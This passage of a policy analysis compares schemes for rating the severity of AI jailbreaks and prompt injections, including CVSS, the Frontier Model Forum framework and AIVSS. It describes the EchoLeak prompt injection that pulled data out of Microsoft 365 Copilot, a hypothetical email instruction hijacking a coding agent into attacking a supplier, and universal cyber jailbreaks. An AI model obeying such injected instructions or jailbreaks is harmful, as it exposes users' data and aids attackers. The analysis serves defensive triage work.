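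Standard cybersecurity ratings don't help much, because such a jailbreak scores 0.0 on CVSS. Developers are left with their own policies, which have no common scale. A developer might ban the account, train a classifier or do nothing, and an outsider couldn't compare its decision with another company's.

As in Anthropic's draft, the baseline changes over time, so a jailbreak that scores 2 for gain in 2026 might score 0 in 2028. With a shared scale, two companies assessing similar jailbreaks in the same week also need to compare them with the same tools, but one may know about a black-market service that the other has never heard of. The Forum already has a way for its members to share information about threats, and it would be sensible to use it to share a dated list of comparison tools.

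### What changed since July

Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to the Forum's framework and suggests, without confirmation, that Anthropic may have helped write the Forum's version. The components are the same, but the scoring is quite different.

| | Anthropic's July draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points | Up to 4 for capability gain and reportedly up to 2 for each of the others | 0 to 3 for every component |
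| Severity and likelihood | One sum of all four scores | A score for each, then added |
| Role of capability gain | Has the most points, and a 0 ends the scoring | Sets a floor and a ceiling |
| Easy technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret | Scores 0 for discoverability | 0 requires high cost, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Result | None, Low, Medium, High or Critical | Low to Critical, with a 0 for gain left to other procedures |

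With equal grades, capability gain makes up a quarter of the maximum total, down from 40 per cent in July. The change makes sense mainly because of the floor and ceiling, which give gain more influence than its points do. The Forum justifies them by the importance of capability gain. They also correct a weakness of the July sum, which could rank a mild but popular jailbreak above a dangerous but obscure one unless a reviewer stepped in.

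The two documents use "floor" differently. In Anthropic's draft, the floor is the calculated level, which a reviewer may raise but not lower. In the Forum's framework, capability gain sets the floor during the calculation, which leaves less to a reviewer's judgement as long as everyone agrees on the gain.

Separating severity from likelihood should make disagreements easier to follow. A government might care mostly about severity, while a developer choosing what to patch also needs to know how many people could use the technique. But adding the two scores combines them again. A High rating could describe a dangerous jailbreak that few people know or a moderately useful one that is public, so a developer that publishes only the band leaves out the distinction the framework was designed to show. CVSS avoids this by listing the vector next to the score, and developers could list the four grades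 just as easily.

The change to discovery is an improvement. Under Anthropic's draft, a simple trick that a researcher finds by chance and reports privately scores 0 for discoverability because the researcher is keeping it quiet. Under the Forum's wording, the grade can reflect the possibility that other people will find the same trick.

### Who should own the scale

Like Anthropic's draft, the Forum's framework does not yet have an independent second scorer, a role NVD fills for CVSS. The companies that wrote the rules also hold the models, the conversation logs and the reports from researchers.

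There are good practical reasons for developers to lead. A grade of 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as capable as the same model without safeguards, and an assessor needs access to the model without safeguards to check this. Usually only the developer and a few testers have that access. Developers also see attempted jailbreaks before anyone else and have to decide within hours whether to act. They already have a reason to agree with one another, since jailbreak techniques often carry over between their models.

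The ratings' main weakness is credibility. The Forum's public rubric would partly address Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about secret grading, but a company could still give a jailbreak of its own model a 0 for gain, which removes it from the scale. The rubric also doesn't bind developers outside the Forum, whose six members do not include the maker of Grok or any Chinese company.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues for a neutral owner and calls OWASP's AIVSS project the most natural home because of its scope and founding members. Those members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as the newsletter's author, who therefore has an interest in the choice.

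OWASP could take over the scale and maintain the Forum's four components under its own rules for membership and comment, rather than use the AIVSS formula, which doesn't account for what a jailbroken chatbot produces. But OWASP can't run a company's model with its safeguards removed, so the developer would still have to supply the evidence for a high grade.

Resilient Cyber's bigger worry is that every developer and regulator will have its own scale, and security teams will have to translate between them. This has already begun. According to Thal, 0DIN's jailbreak score covers subjects such as genetic manipulation and copyright violations, which are not cyberattacks. A jailbreak that reproduces a copyrighted book could therefore score high on 0DIN's scale and have no rating on the Forum's. 0DIN's subjects might also exclude a jailbreak that the Forum would rate Critical because it gives skilled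 hackers something new.

Whoever owns the scale will need to maintain it for a long time, because better safeguards can make jailbreaks rarer or harder to produce but cannot eliminate them. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who sits on the AIVSS review board, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

A workable arrangement would have a neutral body keep the rubric and the list of comparison tools, developers assign the first grades, and an outside tester check disputed grades. Independent checks are feasible, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed when it verified Anthropic's figure for how often its new classifier blocked the Fable 5 bypass. That was a check of a fix, though, and checking a capability gain would take more work.

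### How governments might use the ratings

CNAS wrote its proposals in late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Its main complaint was that the government had no regular procedure for deciding how serious a jailbreak was. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process in which they receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, assess the risk, share the findings within the government and authorise public disclosure when it is safe.

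Testing across companies is the most useful step for a rating. If CAISI got the same results with the same technique on four models, it would know that the problem wasn't specific to one developer. If it also gave the same tasks to public models without a jailbreak, it could measure capability gain directly and wouldn't need to rely on the developer's baseline.

CNAS proposes four axes of its own, which overlap with the Forum's:

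| CNAS axis | Lowest | Highest | Closest Forum component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universality | Works for a single prompt | Works for many prompts in several domains | Capability scope |
| Depth | Works in a single exchange | Works on long tasks that the model carries out as an agent | Partly ease of deployment |
| Unlocks | Minor or already available capabilities | Severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach | Capability gain |
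| Diffusion | One sophisticated team can do it | The prompt is public | Ease of discovery |

CNAS doesn't limit its axes to cyberattacks, so they could also apply to the chemical weapon jailbreak that the Forum's framework leaves out. CNAS doesn't assign points or say how to combine the axes.

The clearest omission from the Forum's framework is an axis for depth. A jailbreak that works for one answer may fail when the model has to carry out fifty steps, and real cyberattacks have many steps. According to CNAS, AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to agentic work. This extension would probably affect the ease of deployment score, since a 3 requires an automated attack, and perhaps the capability gain score. A reader of the final rating couldn't tell whether the jailbreak had become more useful or just easier to operate.

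CNAS wants the strength of the government's response to match the assessed risk. For the model itself, responses range from patching one jailbreak to cutting off public access, with wider safeguard changes and identity checks for users in between. The government could also help protect likely targets, for example by strengthening computer systems against attacks that a jailbreak makes possible. CNAS doesn't say which assessment should lead to which response. It says the process would better inform the government's decisions rather than make them.

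In its February report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum says that companies must also weigh the benefits their models provide to defenders. None of the Forum's four components measures these benefits, and none should, because the benefits don't make a jailbreak any less dangerous. But an official deciding whether to cut off a model that thousands of companies use to fix their software has to consider those benefits, so a Critical rating alone wouldn't justify doing so.

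For years, US federal agencies set deadlines for repairing conventional software flaws mainly by CVSS Base scores, which leave out whether anyone is exploiting them. Resilient Cyber reports that BOD 26-04, a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has replaced that approach with the SSVC decision tree. A rule that automatically restricted any model with a Critical jailbreak would repeat the mistake of relying mainly on a severity score, and it would give developers a strong reason to grade their own jailbreaks as High instead of Critical.

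The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks*, relaying a Politico report, says that in June the White House and Anthropic discussed creating standard benchmarks for the severity of security problems in new models, which could guide government intervention. By August the White House was working on a broader framework for vetting powerful models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported on 4 August that the administration had reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others and had no plans to publish it.

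A classified benchmark determines whether a model's cyber abilities are advanced enough to need vetting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As of mid-August, the administration hadn't said which models the framework would cover or when testing would start, and no participant had publicly described a final agreement. If the June talks also produced a scale for jailbreaks, it isn't public.

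Some secrecy is reasonable. Campus Technology points out that detailed tests of offensive ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems, but that secrecy keeps customers, smaller developers and researchers from knowing whether the government is applying its rules consistently. The risk of helping attackers applies much more to the test tasks than to the grading rules. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that a 3 for deployment means a novice can run an automated attack. The government could keep its tasks classified and still publish its ratings on a public scale such as the Forum's.

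The government could also rate the models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and pathogen laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would require certain safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

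A hazard level describes what a model could do without its safeguards, while a jailbreak rating describes how much of that capability a particular technique makes available. Complete jailbreaks of a low-hazard model and a high-hazard one might both get a 3, the Forum's top grade for capability gain, but giving the model's hazard level alongside the grade would distinguish them.

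## Which CVSS dimensions each scheme kept, dropped or added

Resilient Cyber describes Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks (CJS) as explicitly modelled on CVSS, and Tom's Hardware calls the Frontier Model Forum's framework a rough analogue of CVSS. Both schemes use severity bands much like those of CVSS and grade several factors separately before combining them, but CVSS grades almost none of the same factors.

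In the table below, "kept" means a scheme rates the same thing as CVSS 4.0, and "changed" means it rates something similar in another form. "Implicit" means the thing can affect a rating only through another criterion or a reviewer's discretion. The last three rows are criteria that CVSS lacks. Only AIVSS describes how it relates to CVSS, so the other columns are interpretation. The bounty column covers Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological programmes.

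| Dimension | Microsoft | Google | AIVSS | Bounties | CJS draft | Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector | dropped | dropped | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Attack Complexity | implicit | implicit | kept | changed | changed | changed |
| Attack Requirements | implicit | implicit | kept | implicit | changed | implicit |
| Privileges Required | implicit | implicit | kept | dropped | dropped | changed |
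| User Interaction | kept | implicit | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Impact on the vulnerable system | changed | changed | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Impact on subsequent systems | implicit | implicit | kept | dropped | implicit | implicit |
| Exploit Maturity | dropped | dropped | changed | dropped | implicit | implicit |
| Environmental metrics | changed | changed | changed | dropped | dropped | dropped |
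| Breadth | – | – | – | added | added | added |
| Comparison with available tools | – | – | – | – | added | added |
| Discoverability | – | – | – | – | added | added |

### What happened to the CVSS metrics

Only AIVSS keeps Attack Vector, because it includes the whole CVSS score. Anyone with an account can type to a hosted chatbot from anywhere, so nearly every report would get the most severe value and the metric would do little to rank them. This reasoning is weaker for models in physical devices. For example, an attacker may have to be in the same room as a home assistant to give it a spoken instruction, and neither Microsoft's table nor Google's categories record that.

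Privileges Required is mostly dropped too, but the Forum considers access when it scores ease of discovery. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak can get a 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes elevated access, such as the privileged account a company gives an authorised tester. The CVSS metric covers the access an attacker needs to use a flaw, not the access needed to find it. A technique found with a privileged account might then work for everyone.

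Microsoft kept User Interaction in its rule on clicks, which separates Critical from Important. User Interaction makes sense there because a prompt injection has a victim whose actions can matter, while a jailbreak involves only the attacker. The Forum's ease of deployment measures the attacker's involvement, so it is closer to Automatable than to User Interaction. Automatable is an optional CVSS 4.0 metric that records whether attackers can automate an attack across many targets, and it does not affect the CVSS score.

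Microsoft and Google still rate damage to systems and data, but in fewer forms than CVSS does. CVSS treats a loss of availability as seriously as a loss of confidentiality. Google has a category for denial of service but pays a small fraction of what it pays for data theft. Microsoft's AI table has no row for denial of service, presumably because the older bug bars cover it.

The jailbreak scales replace CVSS's system impact metrics, which describe what the owner of the flawed system loses, with capability gain, which describes what an attacker acquires. Capability gain still reflects damage to other systems indirectly, since better attacks do more of it, but the assessor doesn't have to name a system that would be harmed.

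Microsoft, Google and AIVSS each account for the environment differently. CVSS leaves it to whoever runs the software to score. Microsoft and Google run their own products, so they can include it in their ratings. Microsoft does this through the sensitivity of the data, and Google through the product tier. AIVSS uses its ten agent factors. Spektion, a security vendor, says the resulting score shows what an agent "can actually do and access in a specific environment".

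Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, argues that none of this captures the setting of a harmful answer. Writing for Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, she gives the example of a model that produces hateful language on demand. The company deploying the model faces very different exposure if this happens in marketing for a children's book than if it happens on an internal page. The CVSS Environmental metrics don't help, because the answer damages nothing they measure.

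Intigriti's solution is to write a severity table with each customer, based on that customer's worst case. Intigriti sells this service, but its example is still convincing. The drawback is that "Critical" no longer means the same thing at a bank as at a games company, so the table is no use to a government or a second developer trying to compare findings.

### Breadth and the comparison with other tools

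CVSS has no metric for how many different things a flaw lets an attacker do. It hardly needs one for conventional flaws, because a flaw that lets an attacker run any code on a machine will already be rated High for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. With a jailbreak, the range of requests it unlocks is separate from the quality of the answers.

Schemes also disagree about what breadth should count. The Forum counts unrelated categories of attack, and Anthropic's draft counts targets, tasks and types of vulnerability. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which sets out the formula behind that bounty programme's score for jailbreaks, also counts companies and models:

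`Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)`

Each term is a fraction. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects 3 of 5 vendors (0.6), 7 of 10 models (0.7) and 2 of 3 subjects (0.667), and its output is 80 per cent faithful to what the attacker wanted. The technique scores 6.95. The vendor, model and subject terms, which all measure breadth, make up 70 per cent of the weight. No term measures whether the attacker could have got the same material elsewhere.

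A hypothetical jailbreak works on one model from one vendor, can't be adapted to other subjects, and gives perfect instructions for a single weapon. It would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.30), or 3.65, about half the score of 0DIN's example. The formula may suit a company that buys techniques to warn many vendors. As a measure of harm, though, it can't give a narrow technique a high score however dangerous the output is, which is the weakness the Forum's floor was meant to fix.

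Counting vendors records something useful that Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework omit. If a technique works on only one model, the developer can switch that model off or patch it, but if it works on seven, patching one leaves the other six vulnerable.

The comparison with available tools departs further from CVSS, which scores a flaw without considering whether the attacker has another way in. If a server has two flaws that each give complete control, both are rated Critical, although fixing only one achieves very little. A comparative rule would score each flaw lower because the attacker could use the other.

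Suppose two companies' models are equally capable and each has an equally useful jailbreak. If the baseline includes jailbroken models, each company can point to the other's model and grade its own jailbreak's capability gain 0, so neither jailbreak gets a rating. The Forum's framework needs a rule for this case. The sensible rule would exclude from the baseline any model that gives the same help only because somebody has broken its safeguards, at least while its developer is trying to fix them.

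### DREAD and discoverability

Microsoft scored discoverability before, in a method called DREAD, which rated damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Cyral, a security vendor, traces DREAD to the second edition of *Writing Secure Code* (2002), by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc. Shostack (2008), in a talk he gave while working at Microsoft, also dates it to 2002.

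An analyst gave each item up to 10 points and took the average. *DREAD Threat Modeling*, a teaching text, scores discoverability at 0 for a flaw that is hard to discover, 8 for one that is already public, and 10 for one visible in a web page's address bar or a form.

Adam Shostack explains what went wrong with DREAD in *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Nobody could say what separated a 6 for damage from a 7, so raters disagreed, especially in the middle of the scale. Teams then set a cut-off, such as fixing everything above 6.5, so that vague difference decided whether a flaw was fixed. Raters also tended to underestimate how easily outsiders would discover flaws in their own product.

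Another problem with discoverability was that it could change overnight. Shostack imagines a flaw whose discoverability rises from 1 on Monday to 10 on Tuesday because somebody has posted it to a public mailing list. Since the score is the average of five items, the jump of 9 adds 1.8. A flaw that scored 5.5 on Monday, below the cut-off, would score 7.3 on Tuesday and need an urgent fix, though the flaw itself had not changed.

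Microsoft used a system other than DREAD to rate flaws reported from outside, and the two systems sometimes gave the same flaw different ratings. According to Shostack, this happened repeatedly and led the company to adopt the bug bar. *DREAD Threat Modeling* says instead that another Microsoft method, STRIDE, superseded DREAD. Shostack's version is more plausible because STRIDE sorts threats into types and doesn't rate them, so it couldn't have replaced DREAD as a rating system. The AI severity table descends from the bug bar, which may be why the table has no entry for discoverability.

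The original book seems to have anticipated the difficulty, since Cyral says it told analysts always to assume the maximum for discoverability. That adds 2 points to every average without changing the ranking, so analysts who followed the instruction were in effect scoring only four things. FIRST similarly told CVSS analysts to assume that the attacker knows the flaw.

Discoverability, a criterion that Microsoft once dropped, made up a fifth of a DREAD score. It reportedly makes up a fifth of the points in Anthropic's draft. The framework from the Forum, of which Microsoft is a founding member, restores the criterion as ease of discovery and gives it a quarter of the points.

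There are now better reasons to score how easily others will find a flaw. A vendor can usually close a software flaw with one patch, so secrecy matters only briefly. But a developer may never block every variant of a jailbreak, so how easily others will find it is a good indicator of how many people will use it. The Forum also uses four grades, with descriptions at each end, which leaves less room for argument than eleven. It keeps the grade in the likelihood half, where overnight changes are expected.

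Some of DREAD's faults are still possible. Developers rate their own models and may underestimate how easily a flaw can be discovered, as Microsoft's teams did. If a company sets a deadline for everything rated High, that rating becomes a cut-off again, and a mailing-list post could raise a jailbreak to High. The safest practice is to publish the discovery grade with its date, separately from the severity band, so that readers don't mistake a change in the rating for a change in the jailbreak.

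### EchoLeak and its two CVSS scores

EchoLeak was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security firm Field Effect says an attacker could have used it to extract chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service for companies. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

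The flaw's catalogue number is CVE-2025-32711. Its record in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) has two CVSS 3.1 assessments, one by Microsoft and one by NVD. They agree that the attack comes over the network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges and no user interaction. They disagree about the damage:

| CVSS 3.1 metric | Microsoft | NVD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
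| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 Critical | 7.5 High |

Scope is a version 3.1 metric that records whether the damage reaches beyond the component with the flaw. Version 4.0 replaced it with the separate impacts on subsequent systems. The record doesn't explain either choice, but Microsoft probably treated Copilot as one component and the mail and files that it reads as others, while NVD treated them all as one product. That choice was worth more than a whole point. Putting the two choices back one at a time into the version 3.1 formula gives:

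- NVD's choices alone score 7.5.
- Adding only the Low loss of integrity gives 8.2.
- Adding only the changed scope gives 8.6.
- Adding both gives Microsoft's 9.3.

Neither change would have made the flaw Critical by itself.

Both scores also depend on not counting the victim's ordinary use of Copilot as user interaction. If an analyst did count it, Microsoft's score would fall to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5, which is Medium. Three defensible disagreements can therefore lower this well-documented flaw's score from 9.3 to 6.5.

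Microsoft's vector also has three optional entries that most reports leave out. They record that no exploit code was known to exist, that an official fix was available, and that the vendor had confirmed the flaw. Applying them lowers the widely quoted Base score of 9.3 to 8.1, or High.

Microsoft may have chosen a Low loss of integrity because the attacker changed what Copilot did. By the same logic, any jailbreak of a public chatbot would score 6.9 (Medium) under CVSS 4.0 instead of 0.0.

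The same record contains two estimates that aren't severity ratings. In June 2025, CISA noted that there was no known exploitation of the flaw, that attackers could automate the attack, and that its technical impact was total. EPSS, a statistical forecast of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, stood at 7 per cent on 16 November 2026. That was higher than for 94 per cent of catalogued flaws, although Microsoft had fixed this one 18 months earlier.

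### Four flaws under every scheme

The comparison below includes EchoLeak and three other cases. The broad cyber jailbreak is a publicly posted prompt that gives anyone the full hacking ability of a leading model, across many kinds of attack. This case is extreme but plausible, since AI Frontiers reports that a recent universal jailbreak got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The leaked system prompt comes from a public chatbot and contains no passwords, though the operator would rather keep it private. The offensive answer is one racial slur that a user coaxed out of a chatbot.

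Each row treats the flaw as if it were in a product that the scheme covers, so Google's row treats EchoLeak as a flaw in Gmail. A dagger marks an interpretation. The other entries are published ratings, published examples or direct consequences of a published rule.

| Scheme | EchoLeak | Broad cyber jailbreak | System prompt leak | One offensive answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS | 9.3 Critical (Microsoft), 7.5 High (NVD) | 0.0 None † | 6.9 Medium † | 0.0 None † |
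| Microsoft's table | Critical | No severity band | Not a vulnerability | No severity band |
| Google's AI rewards | Up to $15,000 † | Excluded | Probably nothing † | Excluded |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 9.1 Critical † | 1.9 Low † | 7.5 High † | 1.9 Low † |
| Biological bounties | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Up to $7,500 † | Excluded | Unclear † | Excluded |
| CJS draft | No rating † | CJS-4 Critical | Out of scope | No rating † |
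| Forum's framework | No rating † | Critical † | No rating † | No rating † |

The EchoLeak record has only CVSS version 3.1 scores, but AIVSS needs a version 4.0 score. Translating NVD's 3.1 choices into version 4.0 gives 8.7. If Copilot gets half a point for each of six agent factors (autonomy, language, context, non-determinism, opacity and persistence), the factor sum is 3.0. For a publicly described attack, the AIVSS score is then 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.3 × 0.97, or 9.1. Any factor sum of 2.0 or more would make the rating Critical.

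The 6.9 for the system prompt leak applies if the loss of confidentiality is Low. If the operator publishes the prompt anyway, nothing is lost and the score is 0.0. If the prompt contained a password, the loss would probably be High and the score 8.7. The AIVSS figures for the last three flaws apply to a simple chatbot with a factor sum of 2.0, given a working demonstration of each flaw.

AIVSS scores the leaked prompt at 7.5 and the public hacking jailbreak at 1.9, the reverse of how almost anyone would rank them. CVSS already ranks them in this order, so the AIVSS formula didn't cause it.

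The CJS-4 rating in the table comes from Anthropic's examples. The Forum's Critical rating is a safe inference, because a jailbreak with the top grade on all four components must fall in the top band. A less extreme jailbreak would be harder to assign to a band.

### When it is reasonable to leave a flaw out

A flaw outside a scheme's scope isn't necessarily minor, because the scheme may rate a different kind of harm. The Forum's framework doesn't rate EchoLeak because the attacker gained access to somebody's files, not a more capable hacking tool. CVSS already rates EchoLeak well enough, so the Forum's framework doesn't need to.

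The facts behind a rating can also differ between companies, as they do for system prompt leaks. Anthropic puts such leaks out of scope because they aren't cybersecurity risks. It also publishes its own system prompts, so an attacker learns nothing from a leak. But an operator who has hidden business rules in a prompt might reasonably rate the same leak Medium.

Microsoft's exclusion is harder to defend because it applies whatever the prompt contains, whether that is a customer's password or an instruction to be polite. Microsoft could reasonably answer that operators shouldn't put passwords in prompts, but a customer whose password leaks had no say in whether the operator did.

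Part of the disagreement over jailbreaks comes from rating them at different times. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. That works after an incident, when someone can look at what happened. The Forum rates techniques, often before anyone has used them to do harm, so it has to estimate the consequences from what each technique makes possible.

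Barlow agrees with Microsoft, at least for bounties. She would reward the severity, repeatability and real-world exposure of the harmful result, and thinks a blunt jailbreak with a bad outcome can be more useful than an elegant one whose output the customer doesn't care about. OpenAI's GPT-5 challenge did the opposite by paying extra for a single prompt, though the elegance of a reusable prompt also has consequences.

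It is unreasonable for a scheme to leave out a flaw when no other scheme rates it, or when readers mistake the missing rating for a low one. A security team that uses only CVSS would score the broad cyber jailbreak 0.0, and its software would file it under None with flaws that do no damage, although "Not applicable" would be more accurate. Companies have no shared rating for the offensive answer either, but this matters less because the harm is small in most settings and the operator knows its own audience.

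Each scheme is likely to rate only part of a mixed attack. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email hijacks a company's coding agent, bypasses its safeguards, and makes it write and launch an attack on a supplier. CVSS covers the supplier's losses as damage to subsequent systems, but it can't record that the model gave the attacker skills he didn't have. The Forum's framework grades those skills but omits the hijacked company. A triage team would need both ratings, and no scheme provides a way to combine them.

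## Whether categories or numbers suit model behaviour better

Four tests help to choose between numbers and named categories: whether different people rate the same flaw the same way, whether the rating predicts what happens, whether it leads to better decisions, and whether it is hard to manipulate. Most of the evidence is about CVSS, which is much older than the schemes for AI.

### Do raters agree?

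Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each rate four common software flaws under version 3.1. They focused on three metrics that experienced analysts had described as contentious, and measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and near 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

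| What the raters judged | Metric | How they split | Finn's coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious download that attacks Google Chrome | Attack Vector | About 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 |
| Malicious document that attacks Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | About 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
| Website flaw that needs the victim to click a crafted link | User Interaction | 76% Required, 24% None | 0.25 |
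| Malicious code stored on a website, which runs when anyone visits | User Interaction | 58% Required, 42% None | 0.02 |
| Five flaws of different types | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

For the stored code, the raters disagreed about whether just visiting a page counts as interaction. CVSS's documentation says it does. Similarly, the rating of the mailbox assistant's flaw under Microsoft's AI table depends on whether asking for a summary counts as interaction. Scope was also one of the two metrics on which Microsoft and NVD differed when rating EchoLeak.

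People with more years of CVSS experience did not choose the documented answer more often. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30 per cent of the sample had never read them. Version 4.0 has since replaced Scope and refined User Interaction. These changes may have helped, but this survey can't show whether they did.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, and 68 per cent of these people gave at least one a different severity rating. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 changed, 27 upward and 24 downward. These changes moved flaws to a different severity band, so reporting only the band wouldn't have hidden them.

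Studies of AI output suggest that people find it easier to say what kind of harm something is than how bad it is. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated prompts for testing whether language models harm disabled people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.86 on the type of disability involved, 0.63 on harmfulness, and 0.43 to 0.56 on aspects of severity. One rater's median harm rating was 2 and another's was 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99.

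So people may be better at judging which of two things is worse than at placing either on a scale. This supports FIRST's method for CVSS 4.0, in which experts compared sets of flaws. The 0.99 is for whole categories, though, and the raters probably ordered individual prompts less consistently.

Other studies had people rate the harmfulness of a model's answers. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), overall agreement was fairly high, at 0.80, but for one model more than 20 per cent of the disagreement was at the most harmful end of the scale. The raters in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) mostly disagreed about whether an answer was mildly harmful or not harmful, and they were almost never several steps apart. A one-step difference doesn't matter much unless something important, such as a repair deadline, changes at that step. These ratings also concern single answers,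 while the severity of a jailbreak depends on how many tasks it works for and what it adds beyond other tools.

### Language models as raters

Developers could have language models do the rating. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave three people and three leading models the same detailed definitions and asked them to label 392 conversations. The models were unanimous more often than the people in all three categories tested. Some of the people put a conversation in a neighbouring category, or flagged a death threat with no identifiable target without working through the definition.

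Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee a correct rating. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) introduces a severity scale for attacks on AI agents that use tools, and compares three models' ratings with a reference rating. The models agreed closely with one another (0.91), and each matched the reference more than 85 per cent of the time. But all three missed every case in which an attack escalated. They rated these attacks level 4, based on the worst single action, such as sending data outside, although a later step had raised the attack to level 6.

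Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, used three language models to rate 56 published attacks on such models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoned training data. The models applied CVSS, DREAD, SSVC and the OWASP Risk Rating, an older method that scores a long list of likelihood and impact factors. The researchers averaged the three sets of answers and checked the models' reasoning.

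The ratings barely distinguished the attacks. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56, and DREAD's damage rating was nearly always 7, 8 or 9. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the metrics are inadequate for such attacks, and suggest adding success rates and finer levels for difficulty. Their conclusion is plausible for Attack Vector, but the raters may have caused some of the similarity. GPT-4o gave the first two attacks identical scores on the OWASP Risk Rating until the researchers asked for distinct ones.

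To check the method, the researchers had the models rate nine known software flaws. The models' CVSS choices matched the official ones exactly for seven of the nine, but their SSVC choices matched for only one. SSVC may be harder to apply, or the models may have remembered the CVSS vectors, which have been public for years.

The models also rated jailbreaks far higher than the 0.0 that a strict reading of CVSS gives. For the eight jailbreaks that need no access to a model's internals, the published scores run from 5.4 to 8.2, because the models counted some loss of confidentiality, integrity or both. Three of these scores don't match the vectors printed beside them. Under the version 3.1 formula, two scores of 7.2 should be 5.8, and the 5.4 should be 3.7. The bigger problem for a triage team is that raters can't agree on whether a jailbreak does any damage that CVSS recognises.

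Nobody appears to have published a test of whether independent people give the same jailbreak the same rating on Anthropic's draft scale or the Frontier Model Forum's framework. Such a test could follow the design that *Beyond the Mandate* uses for AIVSS. Eight people from universities and industry fill in the CVSS metrics and agent factors for 25 selected threats. They all rate the same five threats, and each person rates ten more. They never see a score or choose a band, so any disagreement must come from the inputs. The pass mark is demanding, because even the lower end of the confidence interval for agreement must reach 0.61. However, the design is lenient in fixing the agent's architecture for each threat, since analysts in practice may disagree about that too.

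### Does the rating predict what happens?

The usual way to test CVSS is to check whether attackers exploit the flaws with high scores. Allodi and Massacci's *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compares CVSS severity levels with the security company Symantec's records of real attacks. It covers three groups of flaws: those in exploit kits (packages of ready-made attacks that criminals sell), those with public exploit code, and those in NVD. For the last two groups, the researchers drew samples that resembled the exploited flaws on some CVSS score components.

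| Group of flaws | Exploited, if rated Medium or High | Exploited, if rated Low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In exploit kits | 76 of 93 (82%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| With public exploit code | 104 of 878 (12%) | 3 of 235 (1%) |
| In NVD | 48 of 960 (5%) | 4 of 289 (1%) |

Flaws rated Medium or High are more likely to be exploited, so *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* goes too far in claiming that the scores have no correlation with exploited vulnerabilities. But the rating is little help in deciding what to fix. A company that fixed every Medium and High flaw in the NVD sample would fix 960 of the 1,249 flaws (77 per cent), including 48 of the 52 that attackers used. Fixing 77 per cent at random would cover about 40 of those 52.

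Whether a flaw was in an exploit kit predicted exploitation much better than its CVSS score did. Even a Low flaw in a kit was four times as likely to be exploited as a Medium or High flaw from NVD. The study is old, and it counts only attacks that Symantec detected. Matching the samples on parts of the CVSS score probably also makes the score look less useful than it is.

CVSS scores are supposed to measure severity, not the likelihood of exploitation, so a proper test would compare the scores of exploited flaws with the damage the attacks did. But victims rarely publish their losses. Even less is published about AI flaws, because most evidence of jailbreak use is in developers' private logs. Developers could make a later test possible by recording a rating for each jailbreak when they receive the report and adding what their logs show a year later.

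### Arithmetic on ordinal scales

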